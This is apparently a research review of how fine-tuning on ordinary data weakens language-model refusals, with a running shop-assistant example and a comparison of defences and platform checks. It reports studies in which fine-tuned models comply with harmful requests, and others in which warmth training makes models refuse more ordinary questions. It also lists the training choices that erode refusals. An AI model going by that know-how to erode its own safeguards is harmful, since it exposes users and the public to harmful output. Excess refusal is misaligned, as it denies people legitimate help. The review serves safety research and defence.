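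ASR(θ) = (1/|H|) Σ_{x∈H} 1[Judge(π_θ(· | x)) = unsafe].

Here H is the set of requests, and π_θ(· | x) describes how a model with weights θ responds to request x. The term after the sum is 1 if a judge labels the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. If a model gives unsafe answers to 6 of 200 requests before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards, its rate of unsafe answers rises from 3% to 10%.

The measured effect of harmless fine-tuning on refusals depends on how answers are judged. The simplest method is a text search that counts an answer as harmful unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Another method uses a model to judge the answer together with the request. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, applied both methods to GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers before and after training on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They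 also tried OpenAI's moderation tool, which mainly flags toxic or explicit text.

| Share of answers counted as harmful | Before training | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for refusal phrases | 11.2% | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 as judge, worst of five scores | 5.5% | 31.8% | 23.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

All three methods show a rise, but after one pass it is 33 points by one method and under 2 by another.

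The text search misclassifies both safe and harmful answers. When researchers asked for a scientific-looking article linking vaccines to autism, a model wrote an article reporting no link. The search counted it as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while GPT-4 gave it the safest score. Another answer explained how to attack a website and added that doing so was illegal and unethical. The search counted it as a refusal because both words were on its list of refusal phrases.

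A text search for refusals can give a false result because of punctuation. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) first reported that training on legal texts had raised the share of requests Llama 3.2 1B did not refuse from 13% to 70%. But the model often wrote "I can't" with a curly apostrophe, and the search recognised only straight ones, so it missed those refusals. After Paramkusham corrected the error, the rates were 8.5% before training and 10.2% after, a rise of less than 2 points instead of 57.

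Model judges read answers in context better, but they also have weaknesses. Four researchers on Qi's team compared their own ratings of 400 answers with GPT-4's. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.54 for the five-point scores and 0.79 when answers were divided into harmful and harmless. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, also found that estimates for borderline answers depended strongly on the judge.

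Judges can also mislabel answers that make no sense. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, and it began to answer harmful requests with single letters as well. Llama Guard, a model that classifies unsafe content, labelled many of these replies unsafe, even though a reply of "B" doesn't help anyone commit a crime. The measured rate of unsafe replies rose from 27% to 49%.

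How researchers test the model also matters. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tested a medical version of Llama 2 that answered none of 100 plain harmful requests. It answered 18.4% when they manipulated how it chose its words and left out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message. An automated attack succeeded 31% of the time. A customer who ran only the plain test would have concluded that the refusals were intact.

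### The first results, on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The concern about harmless data began with a paper by Qi and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. They collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories based on OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where a score of 5 meant the model had done everything the user asked. The harmful-compliance rate counted only answers that scored 5.

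They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat themselves. Besides Alpaca, they used Dolly, another general dataset, and LLaVA-Instruct, which includes images and was used only with Llama 2. They trained for one pass through each dataset.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
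| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the researchers used before and after training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on Alpaca raised the number of fully harmful answers from 1 to 53 out of 330.

Refusals generally weakened more when training made larger adjustments to the weights or used smaller batches of examples. More passes through Alpaca did not weaken them further, perhaps because the model was getting worse at answering any request, including harmful ones. The paper also showed that people can deliberately remove a model's refusals with very little data.

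These experiments showed that a customer could weaken refusals by accident. But both models are obsolete, and the rates measured on them are a poor guide to what would happen to a model trained in December 2026.

### A study of 150 checkpoints

A single before-and-after comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined this with two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained each model on 14,624 examples from either Alpaca or Dolly and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each of five passes through the data. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of training. This produced 100 checkpoints, and a further experiment added 50.

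The researchers sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests. Training substantially raised the share of requests answered for every combination of model and dataset, but the exact share varied a lot. After four passes through Dolly, Llama might answer 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed.

Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average rate but had no clear effect on Mistral's. Llama's results at the two temperatures overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one copy could have reached the opposite conclusion.

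Results also varied when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, generally more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. When asked for a cruel message about Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama rebuked the user in one run and wrote xenophobic abuse in another, so a customer who sends each request once could see either answer.

The additional 50 checkpoints came from training Llama on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. The harmful-compliance rate ended only slightly above where it had started, and one pass through the Dolly questions lowered it. Training itself therefore did much less damage than the unfamiliar content or format of the datasets' original answers. The shop owner's emails are also unfamiliar text, and she can't replace them with the model's own answers because she wants it to write like her.

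Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the paper's links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without instruction tuning. If the team used those versions, the models had little tendency to refuse before fine-tuning. They may have failed to help with harmful requests at that stage mainly because they were bad at following instructions. In that case, training on questions and answers would have raised the rate at which they helped with such requests by making them better at following instructions.

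### Newer models and ordinary tasks

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, from the same Canadian laboratory, used instruction-tuned models and chose tasks with answers they could check. For each model and task, they selected the checkpoint with the highest accuracy, as a customer probably would. They then sent it 1,840 harmful requests from four collections and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. These are the results for school maths and for science questions with written explanations:

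| Model | Training data | Task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Maths | 10% → 36% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Science | 26% → 55% | 9.4% → 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 46% → 68% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Science | 48% → 74% | 5.1% → 3.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | Maths | 58% → 73% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | Science | 29% → 75% | 27.0% → 14.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Maths | 44% → 77% | 6.8% → 7.0% |
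| Qwen3 8B | Science | 24% → 78% | 6.8% → 5.7% |

No rate in this table rose by more than 2 points, and Qwen3 4B became much safer. The rate tended to rise during the first one or two passes through the training data and fall later, and the researchers could not explain why. Someone who stops training early to save money might therefore end up with a less safe model than someone who continues.

Whether fine-tuning appeared to weaken refusals could depend on the choice of test requests. After maths training, Llama 3.1 8B gave fewer harmful answers than the original model on one of the four collections of requests and more on another.

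### Medicine, law, finance and role-play

Paramkusham trained small models on medical exam and research questions, legal cases and contracts, or financial questions and news. The table shows the corrected harmful-compliance rates for two of the models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Before | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |

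The average rise was 3.3 points when further runs on data with added misleading statements are included. Medicine had the largest effect on both models in the table. The differences for law were one to four requests out of 200, so they could easily be due to chance. TinyLlama, the remaining model, answered every harmful request before training, so training could not reduce its refusals.

Medical training can make a model more or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they came from. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. The effect on MedGemma depended on its size. The developers of these models used different data and methods, so how they trained the models seems to matter at least as much as the medical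 subject matter.

Training on role-play reduced safety more. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025) reports that training models to play 95 characters lowered their average safety score from 98.5 to 74.8. One model adopted the playful manner of Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, while justifying harmful actions. The risk varied with the character's traits. A business that fine-tunes its assistant to talk like a mischievous mascot has more reason to worry than one that fine-tunes it on contract clauses.

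### Models trained through a commercial service

Results may differ when customers train a model through a commercial service, because the provider can add its own safeguards. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service. On average, the trained models gave fewer harmful answers than the original, whereas Qi's team had found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more after training, also through OpenAI's service.

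Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI intervened during training or when the model answered. If so, their result is good news for customers but is little evidence of how the data alone would have affected the model. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, so they continued without ten of the 440 requests.

Despite the lower rate, the model trained on Dolly produced a death threat and a crude sexual insult, which the researchers had not seen from the original model. Such answers count the same in the rate as a feeble attempt at an insult, so someone also needs to read at least some of the answers.

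This was a small test of a model that is now old. The 2026 experiments on harmless data described here all used open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 on Microsoft's platform.

### When a model refuses more

A model's harmful-answer rate can fall because it refuses more, gives safer answers, or stops making sense. Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 27% to about 5% after training on yes-or-no questions. Training on such restricted formats often led models to answer harmful requests with a single word or letter, so this result is less reassuring than the improvement after maths training.

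A model can also start refusing questions it should answer. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) counted refusals in sets of mostly ordinary questions, the larger of which had about 14,000 each. After warmth training, Mistral-small's refusals rose from 14 to 147 on trivia and from 94 to 261 on questions about common misconceptions. Llama-70B's fell from 633 to 50 on medical exam questions but rose from 18 to 80 on trivia. GPT-4o's refusal counts changed less.

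These are small shares of the questions, but the extra refusals would be a nuisance without making the model safer. Some may not have been refusals, because the researchers searched for phrases including "I'm sorry, but", which a warmer model might use to be kind. The same search would work badly on the shop's assistant, because the owner's replies are full of apologies for late parcels.

### Why estimates of the loss differ

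Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write that training on just 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. They cite four earlier works, but these don't show that any 100 harmless examples will have this effect. Two of the works selected examples especially likely to weaken refusals. A third, according to Fraser and colleagues' summary, used 340 adversarial examples to remove GPT-4's safeguards. The fourth, by Qi and colleagues, used small files for deliberate attacks and large general datasets for its harmless-data experiments.

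The team's own experiment is better evidence that ordinary data can seriously damage a model's safety. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. The score first dropped only to about 4, and most of the fall came late in training. The decline was large, though the score is another model's rating and can't be converted into a share of harmful requests answered.

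*Safety Offset Learning*, published in October 2026 by a different team of Wang and colleagues, calls the loss from existing harmless datasets "comparatively modest", meaning modest compared with the effect of data the team had designed to weaken refusals. The figures for ordinary data are also low in absolute terms. After training on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, Llama 3.1 8B had an average harm score of 1.13 on one set of requests, where 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit help. Because no answer can score below 1, at most about 3% can have scored 5. The averages on two other sets were 1.36 and 1.69, so more of those answers may have been harmful.

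They also trained the same model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, and its score was 1.00, compared with 1.01 before training. With 100 examples that earlier researchers had selected because they resembled harmful data, the score was 1.59. The number of training steps differed slightly, but the choice of examples seems to matter more than their number.

Some supposedly benign datasets contain some harmful examples. Wang and colleagues checked theirs with Llama Guard, which flagged 0.6% of the cleaned Alpaca dataset and 5% of another. Flagged examples could explain part of the damage in some studies, but they don't explain the pattern in this one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 selected examples raised harm scores more than the dataset with the most flagged content did, although Llama Guard flagged none of the 100.

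Three studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't explain why their results diverge:

| Study | Harmless training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | School maths | Harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, *Safety Offset Learning* | 1,000 general instructions | Average harm scores of 1.13 to 1.69 out of 5 |
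| *RefusalGuard* (2026) | OpenOrca, a general collection | Refusals fell to between 60.5% and 65.5% |

The fall in refusals with OpenOrca is far larger than the change in the other two studies. The OpenOrca data might have differed more from what the model would have written, or the training might have been longer or more aggressive. The researchers also used different requests and judged the answers differently. Qi and colleagues adjusted all of Llama 2's weights, whereas many later studies trained a small low-rank correction. This difference in training method can't fully explain the results, because the large fall in *RefusalGuard* came from low-rank training.

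Researchers' aims may also affect how much harmless data appears to weaken refusals. *RefusalGuard* presents a way to protect refusals, and such a method looks most useful where ordinary training does a lot of damage. *Safety Offset Learning* presents data that weakens refusals, a result that looks most striking when ordinary data has little effect. Each paper's choice of experiment could therefore make the effect of harmless data look unusually large or small, even if the results are reported accurately.

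The results also depend on the starting model. A model that refuses almost everything can only stay the same or get worse, while one that starts with a rate of 27% has plenty of room to improve. The "severe" and "modest" descriptions may therefore both be accurate for the conditions each team tested.

The result with 100 ordinary examples is the closest evidence for the shop owner's file of 50 ordinary replies, and it suggests that fine-tuning on the file would weaken refusals little or not at all. I would be much less confident of this if the file had several thousand examples or taught the model to play a character.

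 The customer can find out only by testing the model before and after.

### Whether a customer would notice

A customer who checks only the model's task performance would probably not notice that its refusals had weakened. In the table of maths and science results, accuracy rose in all eight rows, while harmful answers increased in four and decreased in four. *RefusalGuard* found that ordinary low-rank training gave slightly better task results than the paper's protective method but weakened refusals much more.

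Training loss is also a poor warning sign that refusals have weakened. When Paramkusham repeated runs with different random seeds, the final losses were almost identical in most cases, but the rate of compliance with harmful requests differed by up to 8 percentage points within a single set-up.

A broader test of ability might reveal that fine-tuning had changed the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on one such test fell from 8.00 to 6.68 out of 10 after training on Alpaca. But a customer who saw that drop would probably worry about the quality of the answers and might not think to check whether the model still refused harmful requests.

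Asking the trained model whether a request is harmful probably wouldn't help either. *DataShield* (2026) found that models trained on harmless data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, but had become more inclined to comply.

Everyday use would also be slow to reveal the problem. Suppose one in 2,000 of the shop's emails contains a harmful request. At sixty emails a day, one arrives about every 33 days. If training raises the share of harmful requests the model complies with from 2% to 12%, the average wait for a harmful answer falls from about four and a half years to nine months, and the owner might not read that answer. Someone probing a public chatbot could find the weakness in an afternoon.

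To check, she would need to send the same harmful requests to the original and trained models, preferably several times, and read the answers. As with her tests of the assistant's instructions, she could miss an uncommon failure if she sends only a few requests.

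## Why refusals weaken, and training methods that preserve them

If training on the shop owner's harmless emails weakens a model's refusals, the change is a side effect, and she won't find the cause by rereading her examples. Researchers have offered several explanations, mostly from experiments on open-weight models, whose internal activity they can inspect. The precautions she could take depend on the explanation.

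### The first words of an answer

A model generates each token based on the ones before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually continues as help. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), refusal training mainly affects those first few tokens. Fine-tuning could therefore undo that training by changing only the opening.

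*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this change during fine-tuning. Before training, the most likely first word of an answer to a harmful request was always "I" on both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 training steps on Llama 3.1 and 20 to 25 on Llama 2. The training data included harmful examples, so these step counts may not apply to harmless data such as a shop's emails. But *DataShield* found a similar pattern with harmless data, where the examples that weakened refusals most also changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of its answers.

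A simple calculation shows why such a change could go unnoticed at first. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, "I can't" and "Sure", and d is its internal score for the first minus its score for the second. It refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 99% when d is 4.6. If training lowers d by 2, the model still refuses 93% of the time. Lowering d by another 2 reduces the refusal rate to 65%.

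Developers may be able to make refusals depend less on the opening of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of safety training suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method. The resulting models better resisted attacks that write the start of the answer, though this is a different test from fine-tuning by a customer.

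### Recognising harm and answering anyway

The *DataShield* experiments, from June 2026, point to a broader rise in compliance in models that still recognise harmful requests. To measure it, the researchers compared a model's internal activity, h, when it answered harmful requests and when it refused them:

v = average h(request, answer) − average h(request, refusal).

One direction in the model's activations represents compliance. A second direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. After Llama 3 8B was trained on harmless data, its activations on harmful requests had moved much further along the compliance direction than along the second.

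Those measurements are correlations, but the researchers also used the compliance direction to predict which harmless examples would weaken refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 Dolly examples with the highest predicted risk, and it gave harmful answers to 84.75% of one set of requests. After training on the 1,000 with the lowest predicted risk, the rate was 3.25%, compared with 11% for the original model.

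Open questions and brainstorming were common among the high-risk examples, which also had longer answers. Classification and finding facts in a supplied passage were more common among the low-risk ones. Training a model to sort the shop's emails may therefore be safer than training it to write replies. However, some of the high-risk examples were not entirely innocent, such as one that explains how to fake a fever to get out of school.

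### From recognition to refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (September 2026) proposes that refusal training teaches a model to connect recognising harm with refusing, and that fine-tuning disrupts this connection in the last layers of the network. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra refusal training, fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, and examined which opening words each layer favoured. The signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

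They then copied the original model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. A high figure is expected here, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would transfer nearly any difference in the opening of the response. The smaller effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, because it suggests that later layers overrode the refusal.

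The researchers also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For each block of weights, they calculated the largest value of vᵀFv over all unit vectors v. F is the average of ggᵀ over the test examples, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in the final layer was 11.2 times higher for refusals but only 1.2 times higher for science questions. Some of that rise may be a result of weaker refusals rather than their cause, because gradients are small when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain.

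A simpler experiment gives better evidence that the model keeps much of what it needs to refuse. The researchers made every answer begin with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. In a model given extra training on about 10,000 refusals, this cut the harmful-compliance rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a model given only 256, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%, so restoring the opening words isn't always enough.

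### Training settings

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, put much of the blame on the way researchers train the models. In its simplest form, each training step changes the weights θ by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ,

where B is the number of examples in the batch, ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. A high learning rate makes large changes, and a small batch makes erratic ones. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Dolly and reduced its harmful-compliance rate from 15.96% to 4.62% by adjusting such settings. The model remained about as good at following ordinary instructions. They counted refusals with a text search, so the exact rates are uncertain.

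The learning rate may also help explain a disagreement that Fraser and colleagues noted over whether more passes through the data weaken refusals. Kim and colleagues found that at a high learning rate, the damage occurred early and remained. At a lower learning rate, the rate fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with no loss of usefulness.

But the choice of training data also affects how much refusals weaken. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rate of compliance with harmful requests was 16% after training on Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but no more than 0.2% after ORCA, another general dataset.

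In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang and colleagues tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on harmless data. They found a "danger" direction by training a copy on harmful data and subtracting the original weights from the copy's. During the harmless training, the weights drifted steadily in that direction, mostly before the model's safety score collapsed. A tipping point like the one in the arithmetic above could produce this pattern.

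Training settings also affect how far the shop owner can rely on the previous section's reassuring result for 100 ordinary examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, training all of Llama 3.1 8B's weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised its harmful-compliance rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training only a low-rank correction on the same number of examples resulted in a rate of 2.4%. The full training used a learning rate that Kim and colleagues had found too high for Llama 2, and it lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by nearly 14 points. Both facts suggest that the training was unusually aggressive. A small file of ordinary replies is probably safe with low-rank training, but not with every method.

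### What would separate the explanations

The explanations agree that fine-tuning doesn't erase a model's ability to recognise harm. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* similarly concludes, from how a model's loss on harmful content changes with its weights, that safety behaviour shifts to less influential parts of the model but does not disappear. Although the explanations make different predictions, some may describe the same change at different levels. For example, a general increase in compliance would show up in the first words of an answer.

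| Main cause | What we would expect |
|---|---|
| Fragile opening words | Keeping the probabilities of the first few tokens steady during training preserves refusals |
| A general rise in compliance | The model also answers more of the harmless requests it used to refuse |
| A fault in the last layers | Freezing those layers preserves refusals, whatever the examples |
| Aggressive settings | Different datasets do similar damage once the weights have moved equally far |

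Results conflict on how much the choice of training examples matters. In *DataShield*, training on the lowest-risk examples made models safer. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, examples chosen to conflict least with refusals still raised the harmful-compliance rate to 53% or 67%, depending on the selection method, compared with 76% for random examples. *DataShield* used low-rank training, while *When Safety Routing Breaks* trained all the weights. Training all the weights on *DataShield*'s lowest-risk examples, at both a low and a high learning rate, would help show whether the data or the training settings caused the difference. For now, it seems most plausible that the settings determine how far the weights move and the examples influence the direction.

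### When a customer wants fewer refusals

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps refusing harmless questions, such as how to sharpen a cleaver, so the owner collects them and trains it on her own answers. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training can make a model answer harmful questions too.

She wants the assistant to answer questions about kitchen knives, but her examples also fit the goal of refusing less often. She should first try adding a sentence to the assistant's instructions explaining that the shop sells knives and customers often ask how to care for them. This change is easy to reverse and leaves the model's weights unchanged. If she does train the model, she has more reason than most fine-tuning customers to test its refusals before and after.

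### Gentler training

The simplest precaution is to lower the learning rate, use larger batches, or combine the gradients from several batches before each weight update. Kim and colleagues tested these changes on harmless data and found that they reduced usefulness little or not at all. The right values depend on the model. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for Llama 2 7B, but from 0.00000002 to 0.000002 for Llama 3.2 1B. An owner who copied a setting from one model to another could easily train too aggressively or teach the model almost nothing.

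They also kept a running average of the weights:

θ̄ₜ = m θ̄ₜ₋₁ + (1 − m) θₜ.

If the average starts at the original weights and m is 0.99, those weights still make up 37% of it after 100 steps. Using the averaged model reduced the harmful-compliance rate to about 2.7%, with comparable task performance and no extra safety data. Averaging requires control of the training code, so customers who fine-tune through an ordinary upload form can't add it.

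Another option is to change the training method. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers preserves safety guardrails. The method suits mathematics and code better than customer service, where a program can't easily check whether a reply is right.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and adding one when people use it. The prompt might tell the model to refuse harmful requests and explain why. This method greatly reduced the rise in unsafe answers when Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo were fine-tuned on harmless data, which included school maths and medical conversations.

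Refusals may weaken because a model trained with the safety prompt learns to answer everything when it sees that prompt. If the prompt is left out during training, the model may still associate it with refusing.

The method conflicts with Microsoft's advice to use the same system message during and after training. As a compromise, the shop owner could keep her task instructions the same and add only the safety paragraph after training. She would need to check that the model still writes good replies about pans. Still, this is one of the easiest remedies for a non-expert because it requires only a few sentences of text.

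### Refusal examples in the training file

The owner could also add harmful requests to her file, each paired with a polite refusal. The 2024 survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* reports that a small number of safety examples can greatly improve a model's safety without making it less useful.

Hu and colleagues tested this by adding 100 safety examples to files that contained 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The harmful-compliance rate fell from 16% to zero with one set of harmful examples, but only from 98% to 93% with a more explicit set. Task scores barely changed. These tests don't measure the benefit for a file with no harmful examples, where the safety examples would have less to counteract.

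Training settings still matter when refusals are added. *AsFT* (2025) found that adding refusals worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmfulness rose quickly outside it.

*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) shows that a limit on average deterioration still allows the answers to some requests to become much worse. If the limit is 0.1 and a deterioration of 1 is unacceptable, the answers to one request in ten can deteriorate that much if the rest don't change. The owner should therefore include different kinds of harmful request and read the answers to each. She also needs some ordinary requests that sound alarming, with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse harmless questions, such as those about kitchen knives.

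### Limits on which weights change

Low-rank training restricts how the weights can change, and it protects refusals better in small training runs than in large ones. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-compliance rate after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples was 44.8% with low-rank training and 71.2% when the researchers trained all the weights. Low-rank training also did less damage to general knowledge in this experiment.

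SafeLoRA adds a further restriction after low-rank training. It compares a model's weights before and after the developer's alignment training, and uses the difference to estimate which directions of change are safe. If part of the customer's low-rank correction differs too much from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the portion that lies along them.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary low-rank training on harmless data. Each cell gives task accuracy followed by the share of harmful answers. The last two columns show the SafeLoRA version with the highest accuracy and the one with the fewest harmful answers.

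| Model and task | Ordinary low-rank training | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 68%, 6.9% | 68%, 3.2% | 50%, 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | 74%, 3.6% | 70%, 6.7% | 68%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, maths | 73%, 8.5% | 79%, 6.9% | 78%, 6.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, science | 78%, 5.7% | 76%, 9.7% | 68%, 6.6% |

SafeLoRA improved both results for Qwen3 4B on maths but made both worse for Qwen3 8B on science. A provider that applied it to every customer's model without testing would therefore make some of them less safe.

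*AsFT* instead penalizes changes outside the safe directions during training. It worked across a wider range of learning rates than adding safety examples did, so it would suit a service whose customers don't know how to choose a learning rate.

### Filtering out risky examples

Ordinary content filters look for harmful text, so they can miss a harmless example that weakens refusals. DataShield instead gives each example the score

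(h(y′) − h(y)) · v,

where y′ is the reply in the customer's file, y is the model's own reply and v is the compliance direction. A high score means that the customer's reply is more compliant than the model's. To save time, the software estimates h(y) from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. Scoring 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics processor.

The *DataShield* researchers removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 harmless examples and trained on the rest. Here are the harmful-compliance rates on one set of requests:

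| Model and data | Original model | All examples | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% |

Filtering helped in every case but never fully restored the original rate. The researchers didn't measure how much it reduced task performance, and the reduction could be significant for the shop. Long, open-ended answers tended to score as risky, so the filter might remove the replies the owner worked hardest on.

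*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also gives each example a risk score. Wang and colleagues calculate how one training step on the example would change the weights, then compare that change with the danger direction and a similar safety direction. The scores transferred between types and sizes of model, so a provider might be able to reuse them.

GradShield is designed for files that may contain harmful examples. The provider first trains on the whole file and tests the model's refusals. If the model passes, the customer receives it, so a harmless file normally costs only one extra test. If it fails, GradShield calculates roughly

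∇L(example) · ∇S,

where L is the training loss and S is the model's score for opening with "I" minus its score for "Sure" on a harmful request. Training moves the weights against ∇L, so an example with a positive score would push the model towards "Sure". GradShield removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model and tests both its refusals and its task performance. It rejects the job if the model can't pass both tests after a set number of attempts.

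Hu and colleagues used GradShield on the files with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. With the more explicit set of harmful examples, it cut the harmful-compliance rate from 98% to 1%, and the task score stayed at 0.53. Scoring the file takes about as long as one training pass, which adds about 25% to the running time of a four-pass job, and any retraining takes more time. All the filtering tests used files with harmful examples added, so they don't show how well GradShield would protect a model trained only on harmless data.

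### Repair after training

A small amount of further training may restore refusals that have already weakened. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to reduce the harmful-compliance rate to zero. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. General test scores mostly stayed about the same, but one version of Llama 3.1 lost 10.6 points on yes-or-no reading questions.

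A model that refused everything would also have a harmful-compliance rate of zero, so after a repair the owner should check that it still answers her customers, including those who ask about knives. Making every answer start with "I'm sorry" would need no training, but the apology would be out of place in ordinary answers, such as telling a customer that a lid fits.

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* proposes a more selective repair that makes harmful answers less likely and is designed to preserve task performance. The repair requires access to the model's weights and much more expertise than writing ten refusals.

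### Who can use these methods

| Remedy | Tested above on purely harmless data? | Who could apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler settings | Yes | A customer whose service offers the settings, preferably with expert advice |
| Averaging the weights | Yes | A provider, or a specialist with an open-weight model |
| Safety instructions added after training | Yes | Anyone who can edit the system prompt |
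| Refusal examples in the file | No | Anyone who can prepare a training file |
| Low-rank training | Yes | Usually the provider's choice |
| SafeLoRA | Yes | A provider, or a specialist with both sets of weights |
| DataShield | Yes | A provider, or a specialist with an open-weight model |
| GradShield | No | A provider, or a specialist with an open-weight model |
| Repair with refusal examples | Yes | A customer whose service allows further training of a fine-tuned model |

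Microsoft is known to use low-rank training, though it does so to reduce computing costs. The papers on DataShield and GradShield report no commercial use. OpenAI helped fund the GradShield research, but that doesn't mean it uses the method. Providers may also have undisclosed protections, as Fraser and colleagues suspected OpenAI did.

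## What platforms check before and after a custom model is released

When a shop owner fine-tunes a model through a commercial service, the provider may restrict who can fine-tune, screen her training file, test the finished model, filter its answers and suspend her account if people misuse the model. These checks may be her best chance of finding out that training has weakened the model's refusals, since few shop owners will test their own assistant with hundreds of harmful requests.

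But the provider checks her file and the model's answers for content that its own policies prohibit. It doesn't know that she meant to offer discounts only when the shop was at fault, so a model that politely offers everyone a discount will pass.

### Before training starts

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, so new customers can no longer train its models. Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o only for customers who already used it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows customers who accept the AI company's contract to fine-tune models on its service, including some open-weight models. These rules depend on a customer's history or acceptance of a contract, so they don't filter out people who choose poor training examples.

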